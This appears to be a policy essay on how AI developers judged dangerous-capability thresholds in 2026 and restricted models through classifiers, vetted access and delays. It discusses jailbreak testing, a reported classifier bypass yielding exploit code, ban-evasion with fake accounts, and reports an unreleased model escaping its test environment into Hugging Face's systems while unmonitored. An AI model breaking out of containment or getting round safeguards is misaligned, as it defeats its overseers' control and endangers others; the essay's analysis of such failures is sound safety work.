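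OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI kept testing the model but paused internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1 the company had enough evidence to conclude that Astra did meet the level. OpenAI released the model two days later with its strongest abilities restricted.

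This is the only OpenAI decision in the table in which further testing changed the finding from "cannot rule out" to "does", and the change took 25 days. Computer attacks can probably be tested quickly because testers can give the model real software and see whether it finds a working way in, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way.

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 against a threshold it had recently changed. In 2025, its higher weapons threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the wording to match the threat it was most worried about, and the test became whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. A team with a few million dollars is weaker than a state, which makes the new threshold easier to reach, but replacing a top specialist is difficult for a model, which makes it harder. I can't tell from the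 wording alone which effect is larger, and "not CB-2" in September 2026 doesn't mean quite what a similar finding would have meant a year earlier.

Since then, both companies have slowed down without declaring a new level. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard it must meet before training.

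### What "cannot rule out" means

An example with invented figures illustrates Ho and Berg's point that low scores are more informative than high ones. Suppose one in five new models has crossed some level, and a test flags 95% of those models and 60% of the rest. A model that the test doesn't flag has only a 3% chance of having crossed the level. A flagged model has a 28% chance, which is higher than the 20% before the test but far from proof.

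If scores rise until the test also flags 95% of the models that haven't crossed the threshold, the chance that a flagged model has crossed it stays at 20%, and the developer learns nothing from the test. Several biology tests are now close to this point. Anthropic has described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research, where showing that a model hadn't crossed had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It responded by promising a report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

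Acting on a 28% chance that a model is dangerous is reasonable if the possible harm is large enough. In the example, safeguards are worth having if missing a dangerous model would do more than about 2.5 times as much harm as restricting a safe one. The harm from a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily meet that condition.

Acting as a precaution can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Biologists and security researchers lose useful help, and newspapers report that a model "reached" a level when the company said only that it might have. These are good reasons to make the safeguards narrower and to publish the basis for each decision, but not to wait for proof, which in biology might have to come from an attack.

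Precaution also makes the levels that companies declare weaker evidence of how much skill misuse requires. Once OpenAI has safeguards for High in place, it can reuse them for the next model, so it has less reason to find out whether that model has really crossed the High threshold. The declared levels show when companies stopped being confident that their models were safe without extra protection, not when a novice first became able to do something new.

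### Can developers be trusted to judge themselves?

The people who approve these assessments run companies that make money by releasing models. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this after Anthropic revised its policy in 2024. In the thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one wrote that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy, since holding back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model hadn't crossed a threshold.

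That reply was never very reassuring, and it fits the current policy less well. The same two people now have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can report policy breaches anonymously, and with its board and trust after approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

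Companies have made findings against their own interests. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level, when it could probably have argued for High. But the finding didn't stop the release, so it is weaker evidence of independence than one that kept a model off the market would be.

Developers can also underestimate a model. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody was misusing the model, but a developer can make the same mistake when judging how much a model would help an attacker.

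Outside review has begun to fill some of the gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that in October 2026 METR questioned the method behind an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Such criticism is useful even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because the same reasoning might give a wrong answer for the next model.

Critics also complain that companies rewrite the rules as their models approach the limits. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after it had failed to rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. By then it had paused some training and strengthened its controls. Whether this met the original commitment depends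 on whether the new controls were adequate for a Critical model, which was also for OpenAI to judge.

Anthropic weakened its commitments more. Its 2025 policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and only for models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A finding that a model had reached CB-2 would therefore not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

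Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. GovAI's reviewers thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't follow, though they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's record, Amodei has also pointed to sacrifices such as strict filtering of biology requests and delaying Mythos. These are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices, but not that it would make the much larger ones a binding commitment is meant to secure.

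Some revisions correct mistakes, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger. But a revision can also remove a warning. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI no longer treated unknown dangers as a separate category and would instead revise the framework once they became known. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions, although a move from Low to Medium had shown outsiders that a model was getting closer to the higher levels.

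Developers could fix this simply by assessing each new model under both the old and new wording for about a year after any change. Readers could then tell whether a different result came from the model or from the change in wording.

Amodei now wants to take part of the decision away from companies, including his own. Under the proposals Mathur describes, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, and regulators could block a release or even internal use. Evaluators would still face saturated tests and slow trials, and might often have to report that they couldn't rule the danger out, but someone with no stake in the release would then decide what to do.

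## What do developers do with such a model, and how long does it hold?

A developer with a possibly dangerous model can hold back parts of it, choose who gets it, or wait. OpenAI did all three with GPT-2 in 2019. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It also gave four outside research groups early access under a legal agreement. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of one version before releasing the next, and gave the public time to get used to convincing machine-written text.

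In those nine months, OpenAI found little misuse, but a student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish his copy. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers send requests to it. GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private betas, and OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much they could use the models. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse, and it had dropped its waiting list because it was more confident that it could detect abuse. It had misjudged some of the dangers. It had capped the length of answers to hinder propaganda, but a pilot study found that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking.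 Much of the real misuse took other forms, such as spam for dubious medical products.

### What each measure does to an attacker

Keeping the model on its own computers lets a developer add restrictions, or tighten them, after release.

| Measure | Effect on the skill an attacker needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Adds the skill of getting past a filter | One skilled person shares a method with many unskilled ones |
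| Monitoring and bans | Leaves less time for trial and error | The attacker opens new accounts |
| Vetted access | Adds the need to pass as a legitimate professional | An insider misuses the model, or someone steals an account |
| Limited features | Leaves the attacker with weaker help on some tasks | Permitted tasks turn out to be useful for an attack |
| Delay | Keeps the threshold where it was until release | Another developer releases an equally capable model |

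The classifiers here are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block what looks dangerous, in addition to any refusal training in the model. Instruction training had removed the need to know how to coax a model, and classifiers bring that need back for harmful requests. But a method for getting past a classifier can spread much faster than laboratory skill. Once someone publishes one that works, anyone who can copy it needs only about as much skill to misuse the model as they would without the classifier.

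Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for such bypasses, or jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a jailbreak scores higher if it offers more than existing tools do, works for many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. The last two criteria come close to measuring how far the jailbreak would lower the skill needed for misuse.

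Filters and bans work better together. In OpenAI's tests of deliberate attempts to get forbidden help with computer attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. If each refusal also carried a 20% chance of losing the account, the person would have only a 32% chance of getting through before a ban, compared with 78% at Sol's rate. The 20% is invented, and real attempts are not independent. With three accounts, the chance against Astra rises to 68%, so bans work best on people who can't easily get another account. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that groups trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

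The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned show that monitoring catches people, but not how many it misses or how many come back.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and makers of critical software. On June 9, it released its next model to everyone as Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safeguards on computer security.

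Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about computer attacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. If one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For an attacker who can't get past the classifiers, the misuse threshold in these subjects is therefore the same as for Opus 4.8.

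The threshold can still move if the substitute model changes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 is weaker at biology than Fable 5, but if it is better than Opus 4.8, a blocked user can now get more help without defeating any safeguard.

The early tests of the computer security classifiers were encouraging. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. In another organisation's tests, Fable 5 did not comply with any of the harmful single requests, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The second result is better evidence about unskilled attackers, who would probably try published techniques first. Skilled attackers may do better, since AISI made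 progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks altogether, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before people use them widely.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass did not lower the skill needed for misuse, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. It was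 still reasonable to worry about what else the method might unblock.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says stops the method in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it presumably came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted its controls on June 30.

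Other authorities can keep a model off the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the American order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Neither power is much use against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

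In September, Anthropic relaxed the restrictions with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic expects its computer security safeguards to interrupt the average Claude Code session about 60% less often. Some of that drop comes from permitting more, so the figure doesn't measure a change in the classifiers' accuracy. The change could also help attackers who can write an exploit but have trouble finding a flaw.

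### Astra's strongest skills

OpenAI released Astra to its customers in September but gave its full computer attack skills only to a small group of "alpha testers". The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security work.

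Daybreak has two levels. Blue gives approved defenders the general models for security work, and Red gives them models trained specifically for it. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports the number of requests for advanced attack work that the models before Astra completed at each level.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
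| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is Sol with extra training for security work, so the same generation completed nearly every request for one group of users and almost none for the public. For these tasks, an attacker's level of access matters far more than whether they have this year's model or last year's. Defenders approved for the Blue level got hardly more of this help than the public did, so approval alone makes little difference. The figures come from OpenAI's own test and mostly measure how often each model complies, not how well it does the task.

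Applicants to Daybreak have to prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models. A lone beginner would find it hard to get through these checks dishonestly, but a state might not. The North Korean workers described earlier got jobs at large American companies, so approving a company doesn't guarantee that all its employees are trustworthy.

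On November 5, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI invites defenders to apply for access through Daybreak.

### What restriction costs everyone else

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers over rerouting questions to an older model. In August, Anthropic cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%, which mostly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their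 research.

Legitimate researchers' work is hard to tell apart from an attacker's. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Attackers are also rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, and classifiers stop 99% of malicious sessions and 5% of the rest, they interrupt about 500 legitimate sessions for every malicious one.

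Anthropic's own scientists had fewer restrictions than other users. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results they obtained partly with a Mythos model, and acknowledges that the company was blocking other users from doing life science research with its most capable model. In September, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists. At the time, its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations, so most of the world's biologists and security teams had no access to it.

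Restrictions can also leave defenders without help during an attack. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that the people responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this. A vendor's remark is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible because investigating an attack involves many of the same questions as carrying one out.

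The argument for wider access is that attackers can choose weak targets, so protecting only a few large companies leaves many others exposed. In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding its vetted programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the programme's aim as making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which also gives it a commercial reason to favour wide access.

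But each extra user adds to the risk that someone will misuse the model or lose control of an account. If each approved user had a 0.1% chance per year of doing either, a programme with 50 users would have about a 5% chance of at least one such failure in a year. With 5,000 users, the chance would be over 99%. A large programme therefore has to assume that some users will misuse the model, and rely on monitoring to limit the damage.

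Anthropic defends its broad filters by arguing that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. That is a good argument for releasing the model with broad filters, but it doesn't help the biologists.

### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction stops working once attackers can download an equally capable model. They can run it on their own computers, where nobody can ban them or make them use a filter, and they can train away its refusals.

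Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on computer attack tasks. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open-weight models can. When the best closed model can do an eight-hour task, an open-weight model could do one of about three to four and a half hours.

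OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, High for computer attacks. If AISI's range holds, an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, and one with skills like Astra's between January and April 2027. These dates are rough because the lag is an average. It could be longer for an unusually large jump or shorter for a particular task. For example, Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in the Amazon report three weeks after Fable 5 came out.

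A developer of an open-weight model can also judge whether releasing it would increase the risk of misuse. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Even in this worst case, it was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and did not reach OpenAI's High capability level in biology or cyberattacks. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models.

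The study gave good reason to think this release added little risk. But it compared the model with what was available in mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved since then. The comparison with existing open-weight models also has the moving-baseline weakness described earlier.

Developers sometimes lift a restriction before competitors make it pointless. Anthropic limited its first Mythos-class model to selected defenders in April. By September, any Fable 5.1 user could search for software flaws with a model of that class. The restriction had lasted about five months, close to the lag of open-weight models. Anthropic kept its filters on exploits and professional biology.

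### Does delay let defenders prepare?

One view is that restricting a model achieves little, because a skilled group will reproduce it and everyone else will eventually download the result. The history of GPT-2 and the short lag before open-weight models catch up both support this. The other view is that a few months are valuable if defenders have the model and attackers don't. OpenAI made this argument for Daybreak in August 2026, saying that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare". A software flaw fixed in that time stays fixed when attackers get the same model.

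Both views can be right, since the value of a delay depends on what people do during it. Suppose organisations fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After five months, they will have fixed 41%. Restricting the model for two more months would raise this to 52%, but fixing 20% each month would raise it to 67% in the original five months.

Delays don't add up from one model to the next. If a developer restricts each of five generations for five months, each new ability reaches the public five months later than it otherwise would. Defenders who wait until the fifth model exists get five months to prepare for its new abilities, not 25.

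There is some evidence that defenders in computer security have used the time. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. They reported both, and Google had fixed one when Business Standard described the work. In the core of an operating system, the model also found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control. OpenAI said it was working with others to fix them, but did not say how many they had fixed.

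Finding flaws is only useful if someone repairs them, and Verizon's figures suggest that organisations were already falling behind on repairs. A model that finds hundreds more flaws could overwhelm the people who write and install the fixes, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in widely used technology. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes what seems to be the same episode, involving PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The British government took some sites offline as a precaution, and there were no reports of successful attacks at the time. This is how early discovery should work, but neither account says that the finders used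 a restricted model, so it isn't clear that restricting access helped.

Biology is harder, because developing a vaccine or building a system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer than a few months. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up both. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's announcement, gives the lab's funding as £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is mostly credits for using their models. The lab will also get vetted access to some of the most capable models, so its scientists may be able to do work that the filters on the public versions block.

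The lab is too new to have shown results. Sella Nevo of RAND told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". One possible measure is a law requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. These checks would make materials harder to obtain whichever model an attacker used, including one running on their own computer. The heads of several AI companies have joined scientists in asking the US government to make screening compulsory, but it had not done so when Hindustan Times reported on the request.
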